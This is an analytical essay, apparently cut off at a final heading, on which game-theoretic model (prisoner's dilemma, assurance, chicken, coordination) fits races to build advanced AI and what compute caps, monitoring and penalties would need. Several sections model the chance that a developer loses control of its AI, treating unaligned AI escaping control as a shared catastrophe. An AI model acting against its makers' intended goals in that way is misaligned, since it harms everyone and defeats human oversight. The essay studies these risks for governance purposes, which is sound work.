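# Which Game Do AI Governance Proposals Assume? Prisoner's Dilemma, Assurance, Chicken and Coordination

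## The four games and how to tell them apart

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Economists and political scientists use it to analyse price wars, arms races and treaties. Writers on AI governance use it to ask when companies or states competing to build advanced AI could agree to hold back, and what such an agreement would need in order to last.

Holding back can take several forms. A compute limit caps the computation a developer may use, usually to train a single model. A safety standard sets requirements, such as tests for dangerous capabilities or protection against theft, that a developer has to meet before it trains or releases a model. A pause halts the training of more capable models for a fixed time or until some condition holds.

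Suppose two rival companies or governments, A and B, sign a cap on training compute. Each promises not to train any model with more than an agreed number of arithmetic operations, and each owns enough chips to break the promise. A supporter of the cap argues that neither side wants to build systems it cannot control, and that each continues only because it expects the other to. The supporter concludes that the cap will last if each side is shown that the other is holding back. A critic replies that a side that saw its rival hold back would take the chance to pull ahead, so the cap would restrain only a side honest enough to keep it.

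The supporter and the critic may agree about the chips, the research and the dangers, but they disagree about what each party would do if it were sure that the other was keeping to the cap. If the supporter is right, each would comply once it had proof of the other's restraint, so the cap mainly needs verification (finding out whether a party complies). If the critic is right, each would see the same proof as a chance to gain by breaking the cap, so the cap also needs enforcement, which leaves a party worse off if it doesn't comply.

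### Players, payoffs and equilibria

A game, in the technical sense, consists of players, the choices open to each, and payoffs, which are numbers that show how each player ranks the possible outcomes. With the cap, each player can restrain (keep to the cap) or race (exceed it), so two players have four possible outcomes. A player's payoff is T (temptation) if it races alone, R (reward) if both restrain, P (punishment) if both race, and S (sucker) if it restrains alone.

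A choice is dominant if it is better for a player whatever the other player does. An equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing its own choice alone. An equilibrium can still be bad for both players, because they might both do better if they changed their choices together.

In the first three tables, 4 is a player's best outcome and 1 is its worst, and A's payoff is listed before B's. The numbers are only ranks, so 4 does not mean twice as good as 2.

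Table 1. Prisoner's dilemma (T > R > P > S)

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 (equilibrium) |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by restraining and 2 by racing. Racing is therefore the dominant strategy for A, and likewise for B. Both race and get 2, although both would have gotten 3 if they had restrained. The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story about two arrested suspects. Each does better by confessing whatever the other does, so both confess and get longer sentences than if both had kept quiet. Signing the cap does not by itself change the outcome, because the payoffs stay the same.

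Table 2. Assurance game (here R > T > P > S)

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 (equilibrium) | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 (equilibrium) |

The assurance game differs from the prisoner's dilemma only in that T and R have swapped places. Each player now prefers to restrain if it is sure the other will, but still prefers to race if it expects the other to race. Neither choice is dominant, and mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria. Both players like mutual restraint best, but they may not reach it. Racing never brings A less than 2, while restraining can bring it 1, so a player in doubt may race for safety. How much doubt it takes to make racing the better choice depends on the sizes of the payoffs, which ranks do not show. Many writers call this game the stag hunt, after Rousseau's hunters, who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their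 posts, while any of them can leave and catch a hare alone.

Table 3. Chicken (T > R > S > P)

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 2, 4 (equilibrium) |
| A races | 4, 2 (equilibrium) | 1, 1 |

Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and whoever swerves loses face. The worst outcome for both players is that both race. If A is certain that B will race, A does better to hold back and take second place, but if A is certain that B will hold back, A races. In each of the two equilibria, one player races and the other holds back, and each player wants the other to hold back.

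In a pure coordination game, the players need to make matching choices and do not care which match they reach. Drivers choosing a side of the road are the usual example. In the case of the cap, suppose A and B have both decided to keep it and need a common way of counting operations. Methods X and Y would work equally well. Here 1 stands for a match and 0 for a mismatch.

Table 4. Pure coordination game

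| | B uses method X | B uses method Y |
|---|---|---|
| A uses method X | 1, 1 (equilibrium) | 0, 0 |
| A uses method Y | 0, 0 | 1, 1 (equilibrium) |

Three related games also matter for AI. In battle of the sexes, both sides want to match but prefer different matches, as when A's engineers already use X and B's already use Y. The name comes from a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree about where. In harmony, restraint is each side's best choice whatever the other does, so they need no agreement. In deadlock, racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does, and both prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, so neither wants a cap.

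### Three diagnostic questions

Mutual racing is an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma, in the assurance game and in deadlock. Somebody who watches two rivals race therefore cannot tell from that alone which game they are in. What separates the games is what each player would do in circumstances that may never have come about, and three questions bring this out:

1. What would you do if you were sure the other side restrained?
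2. What would you do if you were sure it raced?
3. Are there several ways to match, over which you disagree?

Table 5. From answers to games, when both players answer alike

| Sure the other restrains | Sure the other races | Game |
|---|---|---|
| Race | Race | Prisoner's dilemma if both prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing; deadlock if both prefer mutual racing |
| Restrain | Race | Assurance game if both prefer mutual restraint; pure coordination if neither cares which match they reach; battle of the sexes if they prefer different matches |
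| Race | Restrain | Chicken |
| Restrain | Restrain | Harmony |

The question about matching is useful in the row where each player would copy the other. These players want to match but may not agree on which option to choose. The question also applies when the options are two counting methods or two sets of tests and nobody is considering racing.

The supporter of the cap expects A to restrain if B restrains and to race if B races, so the supporter assumes an assurance game. The critic expects A to race in both cases. If the critic grants that both sides would be better off under a cap that held, the critic's game is the prisoner's dilemma. A critic who denies this is describing deadlock, and should expect no design of the cap to help. An analyst who thinks that two unrestrained programmes would be the worst outcome assumes chicken and, unlike the other two, expects A to back off if B is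 certain to race.

Honest answers to these questions are hard to get, because a government that intends to race regardless has an incentive to claim it would hold back if it could be sure the other would too. A and B may also give different answers, in which case none of the symmetrical tables fits.

### What a payoff stands for

Payoffs represent a player's preferences after it has considered everything it cares about. They reflect profit and military advantage, as well as fear of an accident, concern for the public, and the player's beliefs about how likely a powerful system is to go wrong. Payoffs therefore already include conscience and fear, so it is a mistake to object that game theory leaves them out. A developer that would feel bound to keep its word if its rival did may rank R above T, in which case it is not in a prisoner's dilemma.

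Two analysts can accept the same facts and see different games. Suppose both agree that exceeding the cap would give A a year's lead if B kept to it. One believes that A's leaders put the chance of a disaster that would hurt both sides at one in a thousand, and the other believes they put it at one in ten. The first may well conclude that A would take the lead, and the second that it would not. Even if they agreed about those odds, they could see different games because they disagreed about whether A's leaders cared mainly about staying ahead of B or about avoiding the disaster. In general, which game it is depends on how the competitive gain from racing compares with the harm that racing adds for everyone.

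Each player ranks the outcomes according to its own beliefs. If A's leaders think the danger is negligible, A's ranking will reflect that, even if they are wrong. Evidence about risk can therefore change the game without any change in chips or laws, provided it persuades the people who decide.

### Fitting the agreement to the game

In the 1980s, political scientists debating international regimes worked out the idea of fitting an agreement to the game. Regimes are the rules and institutions through which states manage a field such as trade or arms without a world government. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, asked why cooperation emerges in some cases and not in others. Stein (1982), in *Coordination and collaboration*, had already given part of the answer. He argued that self-interested states stop deciding independently when independent decisions would leave them worse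 off, and that this can happen in two quite different ways.

In a dilemma of common interests, players acting independently reach an equilibrium even though they all prefer another outcome that is not an equilibrium. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard case and, according to Stein, the only two-player one in which both sides have dominant choices. He calls the remedy collaboration, which requires the parties to define cheating and each to be able to detect it immediately. He therefore finds it unsurprising that compliance features so heavily in arms control agreements such as SALT, the American–Soviet limits on strategic nuclear weapons. The International Coffee Agreement, which divided a market among exporters, needed similar mechanisms. The public may not share the players' common interests. For example, companies that collude on prices also escape a prisoner's dilemma, but everyone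 else would prefer that they kept competing.

Stein's other dilemma is that of common aversions, in which there are several equilibria and some outcome that everyone wants to avoid. A convention is enough to solve it, and Stein calls this remedy coordination. International air traffic control works this way. A Mexican pilot and a controller in Madrid may speak Spanish, but English is always available, so they always have a common language. Once such a rule exists, a party that breaks it hurts itself immediately, so nobody has to police it. A state that does break the rule does so openly, because it wants to push the others towards an equilibrium it prefers.

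Coordination is harder when the players disagree about which equilibrium to choose. Stein's example is two cars that reach a crossing together. Neither driver wants a collision or a standoff, but each would like to go first. A rule can go by who the drivers are (Cadillacs before Volkswagens), so that the same party always wins, which Stein calls "coordination for the powerful". It can also go by circumstances (the car on the right goes first), so that the advantage shifts between drivers.

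Chicken doesn't fit neatly under either coordination or collaboration, and Stein deals with it in a footnote. The players can coordinate on one of the two equilibria by settling who gives way. Or they can collaborate on mutual restraint, which is second best for both, but they then need assurances against cheating because each would still rather race while the other holds back. So players of chicken who agree to a compute cap have much the same temptation to break it as players of a prisoner's dilemma, even though the outcome they fear most is different.

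A game can also change when players start to rank its outcomes differently. For years, states allocated radio frequencies largely by letting the first occupant of a free one keep it. This worked because everyone wanted to avoid interference. Once the band filled up, some latecomers saw having no place on the air as the worst outcome. They preferred a jammed signal to silence, hoping the other broadcaster would give up. The physics of radio was unchanged, but on Stein's analysis this new ranking turned a dilemma of common aversions into one of common interests, and those countries began to ask for planned allocation.

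Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, argued against treating the prisoner's dilemma as the whole problem of cooperation. He built a separate model of the coordination game and compared the two games while varying the number of strategies, repetitions and players, and the distribution of power among the players. Their solutions had different implications for how institutionalised, stable and adaptable a regime would be, and for the role a dominant state would play in it. Snidal offered the coordination model as a supplement to the prisoner's dilemma, not a replacement.

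Martin (1992), in *Interests, power, and multilateralism*, distinguished four cooperation problems, which were collaboration, coordination, assurance and suasion, but not Chicken. In a suasion game, one state's interests lead it to carry the burden whatever the other does, and the other, knowing this, has no reason to help. Martin saw the United States in this position in NATO, where it paid a disproportionate share. The state that carries the burden can only try to change the other's payoffs, with threats or with promises on another issue.

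She asked when multilateral arrangements, in which many states are subject to general rules, are workable. She concluded that they suit coordination problems but not collaboration problems. This makes sense because a party tempted to cheat in a collaboration problem needs to expect a penalty aimed at itself, and such a penalty is awkward to deliver under a rule that extends the same benefits to all members. In an assurance problem, the institution has the easier task of supplying information.

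Martin and Stein differ on assurance games. Stein held that players in these games need no regime, since both want the same outcome and will converge on it as long as each knows what the other prefers. He gave the example of extradition, where some states hand over fugitives on an informal understanding of reciprocity, while others insist on a treaty, which gives them only reassurance. The disagreement depends entirely on whether the players know each other's preferences. If they do, Stein is right that little is left to do. But rivals who lack this knowledge may each mistake the other for a player of the prisoner's dilemma and race, so a source of reliable information would be very valuable to them. Stein conceded in a note that regimes might arise even in assurance games, solely to provide information.

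Each table shows a single decision, but Martin points to the theorem that cooperation can last when the same players repeat a prisoner's dilemma, if they value the future enough and can credibly threaten to retaliate. Stein thought international politics rarely meets these conditions, because states can disappear and so cannot count on another round, and because the stakes are often so high that fear of exploitation drives them to their dominant choice. A rival that believed a lead in AI would be decisive would have the same reason to discount later rounds.

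This argument rests on the structure of the games. The cases were picked to illustrate it, and their labels are open to challenge. Stein himself came to question one of his. In 1982 he described arms races as prisoner's dilemmas and SALT as the fitting remedy. When he reprinted the article in his 1990 book *Why Nations Cooperate*, he added a note saying that a later chapter disputes this standard view, and the book's opening chapter, *Realism, Liberalism, and Strategic Choice*, gives a bleak assessment of arms control. He now argued that arms races have competitive underpinnings that negotiation cannot remove, though an agreement remains possible when one state is willing to accept a somewhat inferior position. The tables show why a mutual cap is difficult in this kind of competition, since a player that cares only about its lead over the other does no better under mutual restraint than in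 an even race.

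## When a race to build AI is a prisoner's dilemma and when it is not

People who oppose limits on AI development seldom name a game, but their argument usually has the form of a prisoner's dilemma. A side that holds back loses if its rival races, and gives up a victory if its rival holds back too. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the best-known version. It concerns the United States and China, and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The argument of Aschenbrenner (2024), in *The Free World Must Prevail*, has five premises:

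1. Superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage. In the Gulf War, a lead of 20 to 30 years in weapons technology let a US-led coalition destroy the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. A lead of one to three years in superintelligence could count for as much, and could even allow its owner to disable an enemy's nuclear weapons.
2. Much smaller leads might be enough. If AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors, a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from far stronger ones.
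3. China can compete. It can make adequate chips, it has added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, and it could steal algorithms or finished models from poorly guarded American companies.
4. Losing would be intolerable, because a dictatorship with superintelligence could dominate other countries and make its own rule permanent.
5. No treaty would last, because either side could gain a huge edge from a secret crash programme.

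Aschenbrenner concludes that the United States has to win the race, with a large enough lead to use some of it for safety. He contrasts an agreement on AI with the nuclear arms control of the 1980s, which left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so a country that cheated by building more would have gained little. He argues that an AI agreement would instead resemble a world with no warheads, which would be unstable because the first country to cheat would dominate the rest.

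Most of these premises explain only why a side would race against a racing rival (P > S), which also holds in an assurance game. Only the premise about treaties implies that a side would also race against a restrained rival (T > R), and only if the side that breaks out of a treaty can control what it builds. Aschenbrenner blames the instability on "the incentive (and the fear that others will act on this incentive)", but a side can fear that its rival will break out even when the rival has no incentive to do so.

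Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts challenged this part of the argument in *Time* in 2023. She wrote that somebody can come out ahead in an ordinary arms race, but the winner of this one may be the AI itself. She compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Someone who sprints may break the ice under everybody, and the chance that a neighbour would have sprinted less carefully is a poor excuse.

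*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) had already illustrated the point with three simple games. In the arms race, building AI uses up one unit of a side's resources, and a side that builds alone takes the other side's ten units. In the "suicide race", if either side builds, both lose everything. In the mixed game, if either side builds, there is a one-half chance that both lose everything, and otherwise the outcome is the same as in the arms race.

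Table 6. One side's payoffs in Grace's games

| Chance that building destroys everything | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0 | −1 | −10 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 50% | −1 | 0 | −6 | −10 | Assurance game |
| 100% | −11 | 0 | −11 | −10 | Harmony |

With Grace's numbers, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game when the chance of destruction reaches 45%, and the assurance game becomes harmony at 90%. Grace chose the payoffs for illustration, and she notes that extinction is not really ten times as bad as the cost of the research. She claims only that the same rivals, with the same reasons to want to win, can be in any of the three games depending on the chance of destruction.

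### RAND's one-shot model

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), researchers at the American policy research organisation RAND, gave the argument a more general form. Their paper, *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, models two countries developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all tasks of economic or military relevance. Each country chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to show restraint by keeping to a baseline pace or to race by accelerating and giving less priority to reducing risk. In the model, exactly one country always develops AGI, so mutual restraint makes its arrival safer but doesn't prevent it.

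The country that gets there first receives A and the other receives B. (A and B are now payoffs, not the rivals of the earlier tables.) If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one races, the slower country still has a chance x, below one half, of being first. Once either country races, both pay a cost c, which stands for misuse, loss of control of the AI, and conflict between great powers. The expected payoffs are:

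- T = (1 − x)A + xB − c
- R = 0.5A + 0.5B
- P = 0.5A + 0.5B − c
- S = xA + (1 − x)B − c

The competitive gain from racing is k = (0.5 − x)(A − B), because racing against a restrained rival raises a country's chance of being first by 0.5 − x, and being first instead of second is worth A − B. The payoffs then simplify to T = R + k − c, P = R − c and S = R − k − c.

If the rival restrains, racing brings k and costs c, so a country races only if k is larger. If the rival races, both countries pay c whatever the second one does, and racing is better by k. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma if k exceeds c and an assurance game if c exceeds k. (RAND's authors call the latter a coordination game.)

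Suppose being first is worth 100, being second is worth 20, and a country that restrains alone has a 30% chance of being first. Then R is 60 and k is 0.2 × 80 = 16.

Table 7. One side's payoffs in RAND's model with k = 16

| Shared cost | T | R | P | S | Best reply to restraint | Best reply to racing | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 10 | 66 | 60 | 50 | 34 | Race | Race | Prisoner's dilemma |
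| c = 25 | 51 | 60 | 35 | 19 | Restrain | Race | Assurance game |

Only the harm differs between the two rows, but a change in the competitive payoffs or odds could also turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. If the runner-up's payoff were 60 instead of 20, or the slower country's chance of winning were 0.4 instead of 0.3, k would fall to 8, and even a harm of 10 would give an assurance game. If coming second were better than coming first, as it might be for a country that could cheaply copy the leader, k would be negative and neither country would have a reason to race.

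Critics of racing are in effect disputing these two quantities. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that supporters of racing underestimate the risks, overestimate the private benefits and neglect the alternatives. The first two errors would mean that supporters put c too low and k too high.

One of RAND's simplifications favours restraint. Both countries suffer the harm c whenever either one races, even if the careful country finishes first. Suppose instead that the harm occurs only if a country that raced finishes first. In the example, a lone racer then causes the harm with a probability of 70%, so c has to exceed about 23, not 16, before the game becomes an assurance game. With a harm of 20, which is enough for an assurance game in RAND's version, the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma.

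In the model, each country also chooses only once. When Abraham and colleagues let the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives, the returns from progress along the way matter too, but the basic comparison between c and k remains.

### When a second racer adds to the danger

RAND's model cannot produce chicken if racing does any harm. In chicken, a side that is certain its rival will race prefers to hold back (S > P). But in this model P minus S equals k, which must be positive for anyone to race. Once one country races, the full danger is already present, so the other does better to race too.

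An appendix to the RAND report lists conditions for chicken, which the report calls generally unrealistic. The slower country must be more likely to be first, and either second place must be worth more than first or c must be negative. The first of these combinations does not actually produce chicken. If x is above one half and B is above A, both factors of k change sign, so k is still positive and the game is still a prisoner's dilemma or assurance game. Chicken therefore requires a negative c, which would make the catastrophe a benefit.

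RAND notes, among the limits of its model, that catastrophe might be more likely if both countries accelerate than if only one does. It says this would change the game but doesn't work out how. The extension that follows, which is not RAND's, adds a quantity d for the extra harm to each side when the second one races too. It enters only the payoff for mutual racing, which becomes P = R − c − d.

The best reply to a rival that restrains still depends on whether k exceeds c. If the rival races, the best reply now depends on whether k exceeds d, because c is already lost. Table 8 sets each kind of harm to either 10, which is below k, or 25, which is above it.

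Table 8. One side's payoffs when a second racer adds harm d (k = 16)

| c | d | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 66 | 60 | 40 | 34 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 25 | 10 | 51 | 60 | 25 | 19 | Assurance game |
| 10 | 25 | 66 | 60 | 25 | 34 | Chicken |
| 25 | 25 | 51 | 60 | 10 | 19 | Harmony |

If both harms are below k, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. If only c is above k, racing alone is too dangerous, but once the rival races, joining in adds little further harm. If only d is above k, a side does well by racing alone, but a second racer brings disaster on both. If both are above k, each side holds back whatever the other does. Deadlock does not occur, because both sides are worse off when both race than when both hold back. Their odds are even either way, and racing adds the harm.

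The race is therefore a game of Chicken only if the second racer adds more harm than the first did (d > k > c). Two separate dangers of equal size are not enough, so the racers have to make each other more dangerous, for example by cutting tests because the other is close behind, or by fighting each other.

Aschenbrenner describes this effect. He thinks the greatest risks come from a tight race in which both sides abandon caution, and that a two-year lead would leave time for safety work while a two-month lead would leave none. This makes d large and c fairly small, because a lone racer has time to be careful. His premises then give a prisoner's dilemma only if k is even larger, so that governments would rather run a reckless, close race than come second. He evidently believes this of the United States. A government that saw the same danger but feared coming second less would be playing chicken.

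Grace gives another reason why restraint may be the best response to a rival that races. In a spreadsheet model accompanying her 2022 essay, each side divides its effort between safety and capabilities, and half the value of one side's safety work carries over to the other. In one of her examples, the rival puts everything into capabilities, unaligned AI (AI that doesn't pursue the goals its makers intended) has a 7% chance of causing doom, and a side that invests fully in safety has no chance of being first. The other side still does best to put everything into safety, because doing so raises its rival halfway to full safety, which is worth more than the chance of an unsafe victory. Grace says that her models probably aren't very good and that their results shift with plausible changes in the inputs. But they still show that racing isn't always the best response to a rival that races.

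### How likely doom has to be

RAND's cost c combines the probability of a disaster with its severity. Vaughn Papenhausen, who teaches philosophy, separated the two in an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. He was replying to the writer Hunter Ash, who had argued that deterrence cannot work for AGI as it does for nuclear weapons, because building AGI and "firing" it are the same act. Ash reasoned that a side that holds back can't retaliate if its rival succeeds in secret, so nobody will hold back unless the probability of doom is well above 50%.

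In the model of Papenhausen (2026), in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, nothing happens if neither side builds, so R = 0. The winner of the race gains W, which it takes from the loser, who ends up with −W. With probability p, however, the winner loses control of its AI and both sides get D, a large negative number. If both build, each has an even chance of winning, so without doom the gains and losses average out to zero. The other three payoffs are:

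- T = (1 − p)W + pD
- P = pD
- S = −(1 − p)W + pD

P is always greater than S if p is below 1, so each side builds if it expects the other to. Restraint is an equilibrium if building alone is no better than nothing, that is, if (1 − p)W is no greater than p|D|. Solving for p gives the threshold:

p = W / (W + |D|)

If doom is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%, which is roughly where Ash put it. If doom is ninety-nine times as bad, the threshold is 1%. If it is nine times as bad, as when W = 10 and D = −90, the threshold is 10%. With those values, T, R, P and S at p = 5% are 5, 0, −4.5 and −14, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma. At p = 20% they are −10, 0, −18 and −26, so it is an assurance game.

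This is RAND's model again with different labels. The competitive gain k is (1 − p)W, the shared harm c is p|D|, and the threshold is where k equals c. A higher probability of doom raises c and lowers k, because it makes the harm more likely and the prize less likely.

The threshold for stable mutual restraint depends on T and R, not on the loser's payoff, S. Ash's worry about being caught defenceless is about S. A terrible S does make a side demand more certainty about its rival before it holds back, so Ash has identified a real obstacle to an agreement, but that obstacle doesn't make the race a prisoner's dilemma.

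The result is more sensitive to the value of winning. A commenter on the post pointed out that someone who values a future built on their own ideals might think winning is at least as good as doom is bad, and that fast progress might let a leader live more or less indefinitely instead of dying of old age. Either view raises W, which raises the threshold. Papenhausen also notes that if winning is better than losing is bad, a very low probability of doom produces deadlock, because an even race is then worth more on average than no race.

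He also assumes that only the winner's AI can cause doom, which sets d to zero. In the comments on the post, he accepts that without this assumption the game could be harmony at high values of p. Suppose instead that each side that builds adds an independent chance p of doom, and that doom is still nine times as bad as winning is good. Below 10%, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Above about 11%, restraint is the better reply even to a rival that builds, because the added danger from a second system outweighs the competitive gain. The game is an assurance game only in the narrow range between 10% and about 11%. Anyone who uses the 10% threshold therefore also needs a view on whether the loser's AI could cause doom.

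### Why a greater danger might not deter

In the models so far, a large enough shared danger makes restraint an equilibrium. Another recent RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), supports this. It starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other, and finds that adding existential risks that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation. In contrast, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the economist David Tan (2026), concludes that the size of a shared catastrophe does not affect when rivals deploy AGI.

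Tan models the last step of a race, in which the first side to deploy becomes the leader and the other the follower. The AI has a value V and is aligned with probability π. If it isn't, both sides suffer a loss D (here a positive number). Deployment costs the leader I. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

- Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: −(1 − π)D

Each side deploys once it would rather lead than follow. The expected loss (1 − π)D appears in both payoffs, so it drops out of the comparison, which Tan calls the cancellation effect. A side therefore deploys as soon as V exceeds I/π. But deployment has a positive expected payoff only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. When V is between these two values, in what Tan calls the "suicide region", a side deploys even though it expects a loss, because following would be worse.

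If V = 100, I = 10, π = 0.5 and D = 200, the leader expects −60 and the follower −100, so each side prefers to lead. Doubling D to 400 lowers these payoffs to −160 and −200, but leading is still better by 40. The suicide region grows from V between 20 and 220 to V between 20 and 420, so a worse catastrophe makes more deployments irrational for the two sides together without preventing any of them.

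Tan adds that the danger can speed up the race if each side thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose a side believes its own AI would be aligned with a probability of 60% and its rival's with a probability of 40%. If D is 200, the advantage of leading is then 90 instead of 40, and it grows as D increases. Among leaders who trust themselves more than their rivals, those who most fear a catastrophe therefore have the strongest motive to win the race.

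The shared harm also cancels out in Table 7, where P exceeds S by 16 whether c is 10 or 25. If the rival is going to race anyway, the harm makes no difference to the choice. In RAND's model, though, c does matter to a side whose rival restrains. Tan leaves that case out. He compares deploying first with the rival deploying first, and his model has no outcome in which nobody deploys.

Restoring that outcome, with a payoff of zero, largely removes the conflict. In the example with D = 200, if each side has an even chance of being first when both rush, mutual racing is worth −80 on average. T, R, P and S are then −60, 0, −80 and −100, which is an assurance game. With D = 60 they are 10, 0, −10 and −30, which is a prisoner's dilemma. The game changes at D = 80, where the suicide region also begins for an AI of this value. So Tan's suicide region is the assurance game of the other models, with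 both players at the bad equilibrium. Greater danger does change the game in his model, but a side that is certain its rival will deploy still does better by deploying too.

Tan's own comparison with nuclear weapons confirms this. In a nuclear standoff, he writes, a side that waits survives, so waiting has a payoff of about zero and a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. His formula for the first strike is the same as the one for a deployment worth more than nothing. His nuclear case, where danger deters, differs from his AGI case, where it doesn't, only in what he expects to happen to the side that waits.

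### Which assumption fits which stage of a race

Tan attributes his disagreement with RAND to timing. He says that Abraham and colleagues model conditions before the race begins, when the players can still choose whether to run, while he models a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default. As evidence that the real race is in the suicide region, he points out that the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of extinction. But racing alone does not show which game the two countries are playing, because leaders who disbelieved the warnings would also have sped up.

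Grace (2026) makes a related point in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, which imagines several cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, though no one knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. The other cities' hurry doesn't prove that hurrying is in anyone's interest. But it may be good evidence of what they will do next, which is all Tan's argument requires. Grace accepts that silently holding back may make no sense against an opponent who races by mistake. She recommends talking to such an opponent, who may be open to persuasion.

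Even after a race has begun, which model applies at each decision depends on whether one side's restraint can still affect what the other does, and how soon.

Long before deployment, mutual restraint is usually still possible, even if both countries have raced until then. A government deciding whether to permit a much larger training run has months or years to learn what its rival is doing and change course, so the comparison between c and k applies. Tan allows for this. He writes that if monitoring reliably confirmed that the rival would be unable to deploy for a long time, a side in the suicide region would go back to weighing the value of the AI against the risk, and would give priority to safety.

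His assumption becomes more realistic as deployment approaches. When both sides have a system nearly ready and neither can be sure of the other's plans for the coming weeks, treating the rival's deployment as certain may be only a slight exaggeration. Better information could make this stage worse. Tan expects that a laggard might rush out an unsafe system if it saw its rival about to deploy, so he wants to pair monitoring with sharing the prize.

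Even at this late stage, the cancellation is exact only if the rival would deploy just as early and just as unsafely without pressure. Tan assumes elsewhere in the model that time spent on safety research raises the chance of alignment. Suppose one side holds back, which gives its rival more time and raises the chance of alignment from 50% to 60%. With D at 200, the side that holds back expects −80, which is worse than the −60 it would expect from leading. With D at 400, it expects −160 either way. Above 400, holding back is better, and its advantage grows with D, even for a side that knows it will lose the race.

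An agreement's chance of success therefore depends partly on when it takes effect. A limit on training compute applies while each side still has time to respond to the other, but a promise not to release a finished system has to hold when Tan's assumption is closest to being true.

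## Compute limits in a prisoner's dilemma: monitoring, penalties and changed payoffs

Suppose two rivals, A and B, have signed a cap on training compute. Each gets 60 if both keep to the cap (R) and 50 if both break it and race (P). If only one breaks it, that side gets 66 (T) and the other gets 34 (S). These are the payoffs in RAND's model when the shared harm from racing (c = 10) is smaller than the competitive gain (k = 16). Each side loses 10 if the cap collapses and both race, but A gains 6 by breaking the cap if B keeps to it.

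Trust doesn't solve this problem, because the more confident A is that B will comply, the more confident it can be of getting 66 by defecting. Goodwill solves it only if A values it more than the extra 6, which would change the payoffs.

Detection alone doesn't solve the problem either. If A breaks the cap and the only consequence is that B finds out, A still gets 66. Detection has to lead to something that hurts A, such as a penalty or, if the two sides will face the same choice again, the end of B's restraint.

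### Penalties

On average, a penalty costs a cheat its size multiplied by the probability of detection. Racing against a restrained rival therefore stops paying when

detection probability × penalty > T − R = 6

The penalty has to be above 12 if inspectors catch half of all violations, and above 60, A's entire payoff from mutual restraint, if they catch one in ten. False alarms raise the required penalty because they punish restraint as well. If inspectors catch half of all violations but also wrongly accuse one compliant party in ten, the penalty has to be above 15.

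Table 9. One side's payoffs when racing carries an expected penalty

| Expected penalty | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66 | 60 | 50 | 34 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 10 | 56 | 60 | 40 | 34 | Assurance game |
| 20 | 46 | 60 | 30 | 34 | Harmony |

An expected penalty of 10 is enough to make A comply if A expects B to comply, but if A expects B to cheat, A still does better by racing and accepting the penalty. Complying is A's better choice whatever B does only if the expected penalty exceeds P − S = 16. A cap between parties who already suspect each other may therefore need much heavier penalties than are needed to offset the gain from cheating on a party that complies.

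A government can fine a company, but no authority stands above two great powers, so one of them has to punish the other and accept the harm this does to itself. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) includes this harm in a model of competing developers. In the model, skipping safety work makes a developer faster but risks a disaster that wipes out its gains. A developer can punish a rival by slowing it down, but slows itself down too.

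Han and colleagues found that penalties can also do harm. If unsafe work is one and a half times as fast as safe work, individual and collective interests conflict only when the risk of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. Below that range, taking the risk is better for the group as well, so penalising all unsafe work makes the group worse off. They propose letting developers choose whether to make a binding safety pledge, and punishing only those that make one and break it. In the range where interests conflict, this produced more safe behaviour than punishment without pledges, but the pledges still needed enforcement. The disaster in this model harms only the developer that took the risk, so the argument for tolerating risks below 33% doesn't apply to a disaster that would harm everyone.

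### Repetition and delay

If A and B face the same choice round after round, each can punish cheating by racing in later rounds. Suppose each restrains until the other races, and from then on races in every round. (Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger.) A cheat then gets 66 once and 50 in each later round, instead of a steady 60. Whether cheating pays depends on the discount factor, which is the weight a player gives to a payoff one round away compared with the same payoff now. Restraint holds if

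discount factor ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 6/16 = 0.375

Even a fairly impatient player meets this condition, but the condition assumes that B discovers the cheating after one round. If discovery takes four rounds, A collects 66 four times before its payoff drops. The fourth power of the discount factor then has to be at least 0.375, so the discount factor has to be at least about 0.78. If discovery takes twelve rounds, it has to be at least about 0.92.

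The players also must not know which round will be the last. Nobody can punish cheating in a known final round, so both would race in it. Since both would race then anyway, neither would have a reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

### A prize that ends the game

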